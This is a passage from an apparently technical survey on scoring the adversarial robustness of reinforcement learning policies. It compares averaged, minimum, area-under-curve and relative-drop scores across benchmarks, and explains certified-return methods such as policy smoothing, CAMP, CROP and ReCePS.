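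If attack $\nu_i$ occurs in a share $p_i$ of episodes, the policy's expected return is $\sum_i p_iJ(\pi,\nu_i)$. The mean attacked return sets every share to $1/n$, so it estimates performance only where all $n$ attacks in the suite are equally frequent. An opponent who could choose the shares would always use the strongest attack, which would make the sum equal to the minimum return over the attacks.

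Adding weak attacks raises the mean. The undefended Hopper policy that Sun and colleagues tested has a mean attacked return of 1,020 over five attacks. Without random noise, which left a return of 2,101, the mean is 750. If the evaluator added two more kinds of noise that each left a return of 2,101, the mean would rise to 1,329. The minimum would be 160 in all three cases. In general, adding $m$ attacks that each leave a return of $w$ to a suite of $n$ attacks with mean $\bar J$ gives

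$$\bar J_{\text{new}}=\frac{n\bar J+mw}{n+m},$$

which approaches $w$ as $m$ grows. If this policy in fact met noise in 99% of episodes and the strongest attack in 1%, it would earn about 2,082 on average, twice the published suite's mean.

Including weak attacks in an average can also change which policy ranks first. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tested Walker2d policies under six attacks. Undefended PPO has a mean attacked return of 2,639, compared with 1,595 for RADIAL-PPO, because noise, the critic attack and MAD hardly affected PPO. Over the other three attacks, RS, SA-RL and PA-AD, the means are 706 for PPO and 1,006 for RADIAL-PPO. RADIAL-PPO also has the higher minimum return, 426 compared with 336.

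### Averages over attack budgets

A test at one attack size can favour a policy trained at that size. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained HalfCheetah policies against attacks of a fixed size and tested them at sizes from 0 to 0.2. Each policy was robust at its training size, but much less so at clearly smaller or larger sizes. Policies trained against attacks of random size were robust over a wider range.

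The area under the return curve (AUC) covers a range of budgets in one number. The evaluator measures the return $R$ at budgets $\varepsilon_0<\dots<\varepsilon_K$, joins the points with straight lines, and divides the area underneath by the width of the range and by a scale $C$:

$$\mathrm{nAUC}=\frac{1}{C(\varepsilon_K-\varepsilon_0)}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{R(\varepsilon_k)+R(\varepsilon_{k+1})}{2}(\varepsilon_{k+1}-\varepsilon_k).$$

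The result is the average return, as a share of $C$, when the budget is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. The range normally starts at zero, so part of the score comes from the clean return. With budgets of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, a policy that earns $C$ without an attack and nothing at the other three budgets still scores 0.17.

### ARB4WM: agents that learn a model of their surroundings

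*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies this score to world-model agents, which learn to predict how their surroundings change and train their policies on imagined episodes. It tests four agents from the Dreamer family on 20 simulated tasks. Ten come from MetaWorld, where a robot arm does things like press buttons or open windows, and performance is measured by success rate. The other ten come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where tasks such as walking and balancing a pole have a maximum score of 1,000.

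The agents see camera images and carry an internal state from one step to the next, so an attack on one image can also affect later decisions. The researchers used five attack objectives, each with one gradient step and with ten, and counted in how many of the 80 combinations of agent and task each objective was the strongest.

| Objective | Aim of the alteration | Strongest in |
|---|---|---|
| Value suppression | lower the critic's estimate of future return | 32 |
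| Policy entropy | make the choice of action more random | 28 |
| Policy divergence | change the action probabilities as much as possible | 12 |
| Latent drift | move the internal state away from its clean value | 4 |
| Dynamics consistency | set the state inferred from the image against the state predicted from the past | 4 |

The main score averages the nAUC over tasks and over the one-step and ten-step versions of each attack. The paper then averages over the five objectives and random noise. The following table shows random noise separately from the attacks for two of the agents.

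| Agent and benchmark | Random noise | Published average of all six | Average without noise | Lowest of the five objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer, MetaWorld | 0.873 | 0.612 | 0.560 | 0.468 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE, MetaWorld | 0.930 | 0.590 | 0.522 | 0.427 |
| R2-Dreamer, Control Suite | 0.819 | 0.452 | 0.379 | 0.350 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE, Control Suite | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.334 | 0.304 |

R2-Dreamer has the highest published average of the four agents on both benchmarks, and Dreamer-Pro has the lowest. Including noise raises the averages in the table by 0.05 to 0.07 but doesn't change the order of these two agents. Even the last column understates the possible damage, because it uses the same objective for every task, and an attacker could choose the most damaging one for each.

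Zhang, Tan and colleagues call the score "clean-normalized", but they fix $C$ at 1,000 for the Control Suite and 1 for MetaWorld. Dreamer-Pro's clean score on the Control Suite is 859, so its nAUC would be 0.859 even if attacks had no effect. The score therefore measures performance under attack, including any weakness the policy already had without attacks.

On four Control Suite tasks, R2-Dreamer's average was 0.581 when the attacker altered every image, 0.749 when it altered only those in the first half of the episode, 0.808 when it altered only those in the second half, and 0.937 when it altered one image in four. Attacks in the first half probably did more damage because early errors persist in the agent's internal state. A benchmark that averaged over timings could produce almost any average between 0.581 and 0.937, depending on how many sparse attacks it included.

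The paper also ranks the agents overall, with a weight of 0.55 for attacks on every image and 0.15 each for attacks on the first half, attacks on every second image, and recovery with a defence. Before combining these parts, the researchers rescaled each one between the worst and best of the four agents. Adding a fifth agent could therefore change the other four agents' scores and even their order.

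### Defences that the attacker knows about

ARB4WM also tests three simple defences that process each image before the agent sees it: JPEG compression, median filtering and added noise. It measures recovery as the share of the lost return that a defence restores:

$$\mathrm{Rec}=\frac{R_{\text{defended}}-R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}}-R_{\text{attacked}}}.$$

A non-adaptive attacker computes its alterations as if the defence were absent, while an adaptive attacker takes the defence into account. The adaptive gap is the average recovery against non-adaptive attackers minus the average recovery against adaptive ones. For example, suppose an agent's return is 900 without an attack and 300 under attack. If a defence raises the attacked return to 600, recovery is 0.5. If an adaptive attacker then reduces the return to 360, recovery falls to 0.1 and the gap is 0.4.

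JPEG compression and median filtering had the highest recovery against non-adaptive attackers, but they also had larger gaps than added noise. Noise recovered little in the first place and sometimes lowered the return further, so its small gap does not show that it is a strong defence. The gap is therefore useful for detecting overstated results but not for choosing a defence, for which the return under adaptive attack matters more. Averaging adaptive and non-adaptive results would count protection that disappears once the attacker learns about the defence.

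Recovery is also unstable when an attack does little damage, because the denominator is then close to zero. If an attack lowers the return from 900 to 890 and chance variation adds 20 points to the defended run, recovery is 2.

### RoAd-RL: scores divided by each policy's clean result

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) divide the area under the return curve by the same policy's area without an attack or a defence. A score of 1 means no change from clean performance. Their open-source library also calculates mean and median returns, CVaR, the return in the worst percentile of episodes and the rate of early termination, but the benchmark table gives only the normalised area.

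They trained DQN, PPO and SAC policies on LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land safely, and on Highway, a driving task. The attacks were FGSM, PGD with ten steps, and JSMA, which alters only the most influential inputs. Including the clean runs and the defences, there were 192 combinations, each with 600 episodes spread over five budgets from 0 to 0.05. The table shows some of the results under PGD.

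| Policy | No defence | Average of last three observations | Coarser rounding of inputs | Outlier clipping | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, LunarLander | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.429 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| PPO, LunarLander | 1.428 | 1.316 | 1.675 | −16.4 | −11.7 |
| SAC, LunarLander | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| DQN, Highway | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.911 | 0.988 | 0.979 |
| PPO, Highway | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
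| SAC, Highway | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

Several defences did more harm than the attack. PGD did not lower the SAC policy's score on Highway, but the detector, which replaces suspicious observations with older ones, cut it to 0.170. Averaging over recent observations had mixed results, although the abstract describes its performance as consistently strong. It raised the SAC policy's score from 0.590 to 0.752 on LunarLander but nearly halved it on Highway.

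Scores relative to clean return can mislead when the clean return is small, as with the LunarLander PPO policy. This policy performed poorly before any attack, and Mohan and colleagues warn against reading its scores above 1 as robustness. If a policy's clean return is 10, an attacked return of 14 gives a score of 1.4, and one of −160 gives a score of −16. Averaging such scores with those of the other policies would let the weakest policy dominate the result.

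A score of exactly 1 can also mislead. The PPO policy on Highway scored 1.000 under every attack with every defence, including those that distort the observations heavily. A policy that always took the same action would produce the same scores.

The area can also hide a collapse at the largest budget. DQN on LunarLander scored 0.793 under FGSM without a defence. Joining the returns at the five budgets with straight lines gives the largest budget a quarter of the weight in the area. The policy could therefore have lost about 22% of its return at every non-zero budget, or nothing up to a budget of 0.025 and 83% at 0.05. The return at each budget would distinguish these cases. None of the three attacks plans ahead, so the benchmark is weak evidence about the worst case at any of these budgets.

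### Relative drop

Relative drop, $d$, is the change from the clean return to the minimum return over attacks, divided by the clean return. A value of 0 means no loss, and −1 means the return fell to zero. For the SA-PPO policy on Walker2d, Li, Lv and colleagues report a clean return of 4,875 and a minimum of 997 over six attacks, so the relative drop is −0.795, a loss of almost 80%. The score can fall below −1 when an attack makes the return negative, as for undefended PPO on Ant, which went from 5,381 to −3,107 and scored −1.577.

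The researchers call this quantity "robustness" and the return under attack the "robust return". They compared ordinary PPO with ARPO, which trains against the strongest attacker, and found that ARPO policies lose a smaller share of their return under attack but have a much lower return without one. Their method, BARPO, combines ordinary training with training against a different attacker, which changes the policy's action probabilities as much as possible. The table gives the clean return, the minimum return and the relative drop, which is calculated here from the published returns.

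| Robot | PPO | ARPO | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 / −97% | 2,101 / 1,001 / −52% | 3,684 / 1,340 / −64% |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 / −93% | 2,095 / 1,270 / −39% | 4,732 / 2,699 / −43% |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 / −104% | 1,412 / 1,079 / −24% | 4,837 / 3,181 / −34% |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 / −158% | 1,709 / 1,648 / −4% | 5,024 / 2,825 / −44% |

On all four robots, ARPO has the smallest relative drop, but BARPO has a higher clean return and a higher minimum return, so neither measure of return gives a reason to prefer ARPO. The differences in minimum return are too large for chance variation between episodes to explain.

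The same reversal occurs in the large sweep by Andam and colleagues. On HalfCheetah, Radial's return fell 0.6%, from 4,054 without an attack to 4,028 under the strongest one, while Advis's fell 14%, from 4,781 to 4,111. Advis still has the higher minimum, by 83 points. Individual episodes varied widely, with standard deviations of 533 and 729 under the strongest attacks, but each figure is based on 1,000 episodes. The gap is small, but at about three standard errors it is probably real for these two policies.

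The reason is that the minimum equals the clean return times $1+d$. Advis keeps a smaller share of its clean return than Radial, but its clean return is 18% higher, so its minimum is still higher. Dividing by each policy's own clean return removes this advantage. Dividing every policy's return by the same positive constant, as ARB4WM does, cannot change the order of two policies on one task.

Relative drop also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so adding one point to the reward at each step would raise every return by 1,000 without making any policy better or worse. But it would change the relative drop of undefended PPO from −104% to −87%. If the clean return is zero or negative, the relative drop has no useful meaning.

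### Choosing a score

The mean over several attacks can be estimated more precisely than the return under a single attack, and it has no selection bias. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 1,000, the mean over five attacks, each with 50 separate episodes, has a standard error of 63, compared with 141 for a single attack. The mean also depends less than the minimum on whether one attacker happened to train well. Without PA-AD, the minimum of the undefended Hopper policy would rise by 476 points, from 160 to 636, while its mean would rise by 215.

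The same insensitivity is a weakness when the evaluator is looking for rare failures. In a large suite, a new attack that destroys the policy would barely change the mean. The mean is still an upper bound on the worst-case return, since it can't be below the minimum, but it is a looser one. CVaR over attacks lies between the two. (An average of certified returns is a different kind of quantity, because each certificate already covers every attack within its budget.)

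Averages are most useful for disturbances that no attacker chooses. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 training algorithms under 220 changes to simulated tasks, mostly to physical properties such as gravity, friction and motor strength. It converted returns to a fixed scale for each task. On Hopper, for example, a return of −20 scores 0 and 3,234 scores 100. It then averaged scores over the settings of each disturbance, then over the disturbances in each task, and finally over tasks. Because settings are averaged first, adding five more gravity settings doesn't give gravity more weight than friction.

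Robust methods beat standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the most severe. An overall average would hide this smaller advantage under severe changes, so the results for each severity are also worth reporting. Equal weights are still a guess about how often each disturbance will occur. An operator with records of sensor faults or load changes can use measured frequencies as the weights instead.

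The minimum return is the better score when an opponent can try several attacks before choosing one. If the opponent's budget is known, the evaluator should take the minimum at that budget. If the budget is uncertain, the evaluator should take the minimum at each of several budgets. The area under the curve is suitable for a first comparison when all budgets in the range are about equally likely. The evaluator can compute the area using only the strongest attack at each budget, which excludes attacks that a real opponent would avoid.

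Relative drop is suited to studying sensitivity, such as whether a change in training makes a policy depend less on exact observations. It works best when the policies being compared have similar clean returns. Readers also need the clean return to calculate the minimum return from the relative drop.

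## Return guarantees for policies that add noise to their observations

Unlike the scores described so far, which depend on the attacks that were run, a certified return also covers attacks that nobody has tried. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) shows how to compute one for a policy that adds random noise to each observation before acting. If an attacker's alteration is small compared with the noise, the policy receives much the same mix of inputs as it would without an attack. Its chance of reaching a given return therefore can't fall very far, and policy smoothing provides an upper limit on the drop.

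### From noisy episodes to a certified return

The method limits the perturbations $\delta_t$ to a total budget $B$ over the episode, $\sqrt{\sum_t\|\delta_t\|_2^2}\le B$. At each step, the policy draws fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ for every input, adds it to the observation and acts on the result. Kumar and colleagues also train the policy with noise so that it learns to act well on noisy observations.

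The evaluator runs the smoothed policy without an attack for many episodes (10,000 in their experiments) and records the returns. For a series of return levels $r_1<r_2<\dots<r_n$, the evaluator finds the share of episodes that reached each level and subtracts an allowance for sampling error. The result, $p_i$, is a lower bound on the probability of earning at least $r_i$. Under any attack within the budget, this probability is still at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_i)-B/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. For returns that can't be negative, and with $r_0=0$, the certified return is

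$$C(B)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-r_{i-1})\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_i)-B/\sigma\big).$$

The sum is a lower bound on the mean return because a policy whose return reaches $r_i$ has earned the full difference $r_i - r_{i-1}$. If returns can be negative, the evaluator measures them from the lowest possible return, then adds that lowest return to the sum.

Suppose a policy with $\sigma=0.4$ earns at least 100 with probability 0.99 and at least 200 with probability 0.90.

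| Budget $B$ | $B/\sigma$ | Chance of at least 100 | Chance of at least 200 | Certified return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.900 | 189 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.908 | 0.611 | 152 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.628 | 0.236 | 86 |

The formula depends on $B$ and $\sigma$ only through the ratio $B/\sigma$, so doubling the noise would double the budget that each certified return covers if the policy still reached both levels as often. In practice, a larger $\sigma$ usually lowers the return without an attack but gives more protection at large budgets.

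The same episodes can be reused for every budget $B$, because $B$ appears only in the final calculation. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, an episode took up to 0.2 seconds on CartPole and about half a second on a one-round version of Pong, so 10,000 episodes took roughly half an hour on CartPole and a little over an hour on Pong. By comparison, the sweeps of 2,328 attackers took 1,382 CPU-hours per policy.

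### Attackers that adapt during an episode

Adding random noise to the input had already given guarantees for image classifiers, but the proof does not carry over directly. A classifier receives one image with normally distributed noise, and an attack only shifts the mean of that distribution. In reinforcement learning, the policy's first action can reveal something about the noise added to its first observation. The attacker can use this to choose the next alteration, so the attacked observations over a whole episode no longer follow a normal distribution with a shifted mean.

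Kumar and colleagues' proof reduces every such attacker to a simple one. It first shows that, for any level of return, an attacker's best fixed choices do at least as much damage as its random choices do on average.

The proof then uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about telling two distributions apart. Among all sets of episodes that have probability $p$ without an attack, the lemma identifies the one whose probability a given attack lowers most. This set contains the episodes with the lowest ratio of probability under the attack to probability without it.

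The last part works backwards from the end of the episode. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so once the earlier events are fixed, only the combined length of the remaining alterations matters. The attacker can therefore move its last alteration into the step before without changing the worst-case probability. Repeating this puts the whole budget into one input at the first step. The problem then has one dimension, and shifting a normal distribution by $B$ turns a probability $p$ into $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma)$.

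The attacker may know the policy, the true state and all earlier noise, but not the noise the policy is about to add. The guarantee would fail if an attacker could predict that noise, for example from a known random seed.

Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which the policy takes the good action only if its first noisy input is below a threshold. In this game, an attack on the first step is the strongest one and reaches the bound exactly, so no higher bound can hold for every environment and policy with the same $p$. In a real task, a different attack may be stronger, and the worst case may still be much better than the bound.

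### Sampling error and the size of the budget

Kumar and colleagues certify returns at 95% confidence. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives one possible allowance for sampling error. With confidence $1-\alpha$, all the estimated probabilities are simultaneously within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/(2m)}$ of their true values, where $m$ is the number of episodes. For 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence, the allowance is 0.0136.

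This small allowance greatly lowers the certified return at large budgets. For example, a CartPole policy that scored the maximum 200 points in all 10,000 episodes would have $p_i$ of 0.986 rather than 1, so its certified return would be 197 at $B=0$ but only 117 at $B=2\sigma$. For CartPole, Kumar and colleagues instead estimated the chance of surviving to each of the 200 steps separately, using the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives tighter bounds for probabilities near 1. They set the confidence of each estimate at 99.975%, so that all 200 bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. With this method, the certified return of the perfect policy at $B=2\sigma$ would be about 175. For their real policies, which sometimes fail, they found only a slight improvement.

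Policy smoothing was tested on CartPole, Mountain Car, one-round Pong and a 250-step version of the Atari game Freeway. On CartPole and Pong, the certified returns of smoothed policies were higher than the returns of undefended policies under an actual attack.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which continues until one side has 21 points. Each round depends only loosely on the one before, so an attack on one round can take away only about one point. The formula, however, allows for an environment in which one alteration affects all later rewards. If ruining one round takes a budget of $b$, ruining 25 rounds takes $5b$, because the square of the total budget is the sum of the squares of the budgets for each round. A budget of $b$ can ruin only one of those 25 rounds, but the certificate lowers the chance of reaching every return level as if the whole game depended on that alteration.

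A total budget can also seem larger than it is. If each of $d$ inputs can change by up to $\varepsilon$ per step, the total alteration over $T$ steps can reach $\varepsilon\sqrt{dT}$. For the usual Hopper attacks, with 11 inputs, 1,000 steps and a limit of 0.075, this is about 7.9. A smoothing certificate would need $B=7.9$ to cover all of those attacks, and with $\sigma=0.4$ the guaranteed return would be practically zero.

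### Training policies for higher certificates

In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained policies specifically to score well on these certificates. Their method, CAMP, applies to DQN, which estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Ordinary training for smoothing only adds noise to the observations. CAMP also adds a penalty when the gap between the two highest estimates is smaller than a target, because an attacker must alter the observations more to reverse a wider gap.

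Applying this penalty directly made the network overestimate values and destabilised training, so CAMP also trains a reference network in the ordinary way. The main network learns to copy the reference network's action preferences while widening its own gaps. The theory behind the penalty relies on approximations, but these do not affect the guarantee, because Wang and colleagues certify the finished policy with policy smoothing.

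The experiments covered CartPole with one and with five frames of observation, the driving task Highway, one-round Pong, Freeway and BankHeist. Each certificate used 10,000 episodes. CAMP gave higher certified returns than training on noisy observations alone in every task. The largest gain was on five-frame CartPole at $\sigma=0.4$, where CAMP doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. Training with CAMP took about twice as long on most tasks.

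The gains on Atari games were smaller and occurred at small budgets. On Freeway, they were most noticeable at total budgets of 0.15 to 0.4, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel of a single 84-by-84 frame by one brightness level takes a total budget of 0.33. The per-step budget of 1/255 common in Atari tests allows that change in every frame.

CAMP's certificates bound an attack's effect on the whole episode, so they do not depend on a wide gap at every step. Over 10,000 CartPole episodes, the smallest gap was zero for the ordinary policies and at most 0.0002 for CAMP's, so an attacker could probably still change some of CAMP's actions with tiny alterations. The certificates account for chance variation between episodes but not between training runs, so a doubling for one trained policy is weaker evidence about the training method than about the policy.

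### Other ways to calculate the bound

CROP, which Wu, Li and colleagues published in 2022, provides two bounds for smoothed policies, as well as a bound that comes from searching over possible actions. Its expectation bound needs only the mean return of the smoothed policy without an attack. As Wang and colleagues restate the underlying result, the mean return can change by at most

$$\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;B,$$

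where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are here the highest and lowest possible returns. CROP limits the alteration at each step to a length of $\varepsilon$, so over $T$ steps $B=\varepsilon\sqrt T$.

A straight line describes the possible loss poorly. Wang and colleagues' theory for CAMP includes a curved version that also uses only the mean, which it rescales to a number between 0 and 1 and then shifts as if it were a probability. The table gives the results of all three formulas for the example policy above, assuming that it earns exactly 0, 100 or 200 and ignoring sampling error.

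| Bound | $B=0.4$ | $B=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from the mean | 29 | below zero |
| Curve from the mean | 145 | 69 |
| Policy smoothing, from the probability of each level | 152 | 86 |

CROP's percentile bound is a lower bound on a chosen percentile of the return, such as the median. In the example, the policy earns at least 200 with a probability of at least 0.61 when $B=0.4$, so the guaranteed median return under attack is 200. At $B=0.8$ it is 100. A certified return bounds the mean instead. The percentile bound is less sensitive to rare extreme returns, so it suits users who care about a typical episode.

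In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) treat an attack as a change in the probabilities of whole episodes. Their method limits how far these probabilities can move and finds the lowest mean return that any such change could produce. This is a convex optimisation problem with two unknown numbers. They choose the numbers using 1,000 episodes and calculate the bound from 10,000 more, at 99% confidence. A poor choice lowers the bound but does not invalidate it.

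In experiments by Mu and colleagues, ReCePS certified higher returns than policy smoothing on CartPole and Freeway, especially at large budgets. CROP's expectation bound was much weaker than either. The advantage of ReCePS over policy smoothing shrank as $\sigma$ increased. They attribute this advantage to using the distribution of returns directly instead of splitting it at thresholds.

That explanation can't be complete. Kumar and colleagues' one-step game can be extended so that the return falls steadily as the first noisy input rises. The extended game can reproduce any distribution of returns, and an attack of size $B$ lowers its mean return exactly to policy smoothing's bound when the bound is calculated with a level at every possible return. So if the probabilities are known exactly, no valid method that uses only the distribution of returns can certify a higher mean return.

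ReCePS's gain must therefore come from a coarser set of levels in the comparison, a smaller allowance for sampling error, or a mistake. A smaller allowance would fit the results, because the allowance reduces the certified return most when $B$ is large compared with $\sigma$. The optimisation also needs the lowest possible return. The lowest return in the sample isn't a safe substitute, because an attack can make lower returns common even if they never occurred in 10,000 episodes.

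ReCePS also covers other kinds of budget. One limits the number of actions that an attacker can change. As a defense, the policy sometimes takes a different action at random. Another budget limits the sum of the absolute alterations. For this budget, ReCePS uses total variation, the largest change that the attack makes to the probability of any event. The paper's formula for it is not zero when the budget is zero. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, derive the limit on total variation as $2\Phi(B/2\sigma)-1$.

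In the running example, a budget of 0.4 on the sum of absolute alterations gives a total variation of at most 0.383. The worst change of that size moves 38.3% of episodes from a return of 200 to 0, which lowers the mean from 189 to 112. Policy smoothing guarantees a mean of 152 for the same budget. Its guarantee applies because the sum of absolute alterations is never smaller than their combined length. The total variation bound is therefore valid but looser than necessary for this budget when the noise is Gaussian.

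### Guarantees for risk-averse users

A guaranteed mean can hide a small chance of a very bad episode. Li, Panda and Xiang extend ReCePS to the exponential utility of the return $R$,

$$U_\beta=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta R}\big],\qquad \beta<0.$$

For small $\beta$, this utility is roughly the mean return plus $\beta/2$ times the variance, so a more negative $\beta$ penalises variable returns more heavily. A policy that earns 1 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest has a mean return of 0.9 and a utility of 0.87 at $\beta=-0.6$. The utility is never above the mean, so a certified lower bound on the utility is also a valid certified return, though a lower one.

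The experiments covered Lunar Lander, CartPole and a problem in which the policy decides when to repair a deteriorating machine. For each, policies were trained with different levels of risk aversion, then certified with and without risk aversion in the score. Moderate risk aversion in training generally raised the certified bounds, even for the ordinary mean, and the gain was largest at large budgets. On Lunar Lander, the bound for the mean rose as the training $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8.

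The machine problem suggests why. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. The policy then repairs badly worn machines even if an attacker makes them look somewhat less worn. With too much risk aversion, it repairs so early that the cost of the extra repairs outweighs the protection.

Li, Panda and Xiang say their certificates assume that the attacker alters only the first state. Their experiments limit either the combined length of the alterations or the sum of their absolute values. For these two budgets the assumption is unnecessary, because Kumar and colleagues proved that spreading the attack over the episode can't make the bound worse. But Li, Panda and Xiang also state their framework for other norms, $\|\delta\|_p$ with any finite $p\ge1$, and the assumption matters when $p$ is above 2. Small alterations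 spread over many steps can then have a greater combined length than the attacker could achieve at the first step alone, so a certificate that considers only the first step could be too high.

### Averages of certified returns

"Average certified return" has no single standard definition. A certified return is a bound on the mean return over episodes, and the phrase can refer either to this bound or to the average of several certified returns.

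The average certified return depends heavily on which budgets the evaluator includes. In the first example, the certified returns of 189, 152 and 86 average about 142. The average would be 172 over budgets of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and 92 over five budgets from 0 to 1.6. The choice of budgets can also change which policy ranks first. Suppose a second policy uses $\sigma=0.8$ and reaches a return of 100 with probability 0.95 and 200 with probability 0.60.

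| Budget | Policy with $\sigma=0.4$ | Policy with $\sigma=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 189 | 155 |
| 0.4 | 152 | 128 |
| 0.8 | 86 | 97 |
| 1.2 | 29 | 66 |
| 1.6 | 5 | 40 |
| Average of the first three | 142 | 126 |
| Average of all five | 92 | 97 |

At a budget of 0.8, the first policy's certified return is only 86, so the average of 142 is not a guarantee at that budget. The average bounds the mean return only if the attacker's budget is equally likely to be 0, 0.4 or 0.8.

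Averaging the certified returns from different start states gives a guarantee on the mean return for a single budget. Suppose a policy earns either 0 or 100, half of all episodes start in an easy state where it succeeds with probability 0.99, and half start in a hard state where it succeeds with probability 0.5. At $B=\sigma$, the certified returns from the two states are 91 and 16, which average 53. If the evaluator pools the episodes before certifying, the overall probability of success is 0.745 and the certified return is only 37. Both 53 and 37 are valid lower bounds on the same mean, but apart from sampling error, averaging separate certificates never gives a weaker bound than pooling, because the formula that shifts the probabilities is convex.

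Averaging certified returns over training seeds evaluates the training method, because the average is the return guaranteed when a policy is chosen at random from the tested seeds. Certificates at different budgets can use the same set of episodes and all hold together with 95% confidence. Certificates for 20 separately tested policies, however, each have their own chance of error, so each needs 99.75% confidence for all 20 to hold together with 95% confidence.

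### Lessons from the average certified radius of classifiers

Research on image classifiers has used a similar average, the average certified radius, for years. A classifier's certified radius for an image is the size up to which alterations provably can't change its prediction. With Gaussian noise, the radius equals $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier predicts its most likely class for a noisy copy of the image. The average is taken over a test set, with misclassified images counted as zero.

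Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a useless classifier can achieve an arbitrarily high average certified radius. A classifier that gives the same answer to every image has $p=1$ for the images it gets right, so its certified radius for those images grows without limit as the evaluator tests more noisy copies.

The ranking of classifiers can also depend on the number of noisy copies. On a test set with two equally common classes, the researchers compared this constant classifier with one that correctly classified 90% of each image's noisy copies. With 50 copies per image, the constant classifier scored higher (0.565 against 0.544). With 100 it scored lower (0.750 against 0.756), and with 200 it scored higher again (0.913 against 0.909).

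The score also rises far more with progress on easy images than on hard ones. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76, and an image with $p$ below 0.5 adds nothing. To show the effect, Sun, Mao and colleagues trained a classifier by discarding hard images and concentrating on easy ones. On the image set CIFAR-10, with $\sigma=0.5$, its average certified radius was 0.760, higher than that of any earlier method they compared. Ordinary training with noise gave an average radius of 0.562. But the new classifier was right on only 59.3% of images at radius zero, compared with 68.7% for ordinary training.

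The study covers only classifiers, so applying its objections to certified returns is an inference. The objection about unlimited scores does not apply, because a certified return can't exceed the highest possible return. With exact probabilities, it also can't exceed the policy's mean return without an attack. A policy that ignores its observations and always earns 50 will never have a certified return above 50, however many episodes the evaluator runs. Certified returns also have no cut-off at a probability of 0.5, since a return level that the policy reaches in 40% of episodes still adds to the certified return at every budget.

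Certified returns still depend on the number of episodes sampled, which can change how two policies rank. Suppose one policy always earns 100, while another earns 200 in 93% of episodes and nothing in the rest. At $B=2\sigma$ and 95% confidence, with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz allowance, 1,000 episodes give certified returns of 39 for the first policy and 43 for the second. With 10,000 episodes, the first policy ranks higher, with 58 against 54. Comparisons should therefore use the same number of episodes, confidence level and method for the allowance.

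The bias towards easy cases persists in a weaker form. At $B=2\sigma$, raising the probability of reaching a level from 0.99 to 0.999 raises its guaranteed probability by 0.23, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.76 adds only 0.08. An average over large budgets therefore favours policies that almost always reach a modest return over policies that often reach a high one. This is reasonable if attackers have such budgets, but it can hide a large loss of ordinary performance. An average over start states can also hide one state from which the policy has almost no guaranteed return.

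A single value can distort an average of radii more than an average of returns. An evaluator could choose several target returns, find the radius for each (the largest budget at which the certified return still meets the target), and average the radii. A policy whose returns are never negative meets a target of zero at every budget, so including that target would make the average infinite.

Another weakness of radii for individual observations is that a high average over states does not protect the return. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, define a policy's robust radius in a state as the smallest alteration of the observation that changes the policy's action. If the radius in every state is larger than the attacker's per-step budget, no attack within that budget can lower the return. But a policy with a high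 average radius can still have small radii in important states. In Pong, for example, a small radius matters far more when the ball is about to reach the paddle than when it is moving away.

Sun, Mao and colleagues recommend reporting a classifier's certified accuracy at several radii, or the full distribution of $p$ over the test set. The equivalents for a policy are its certified return at each budget, including zero, and the distribution of its returns over the noisy episodes. A reader can use that distribution, the number of episodes and $\sigma$ to calculate the certified return at any budget, and can then average over the budgets that matter.

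## Worst cases found by searching the actions an attacker can force

Policy smoothing has to allow for one alteration ruining the rest of the episode, but an evaluator with a simulator can check what happens after an alteration. An observation attack does harm only through the actions it causes, so the evaluator can work out which actions an attacker could force at each step, try them in the simulator and record the lowest return, without needing a suite of attacks.

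### Reachable actions

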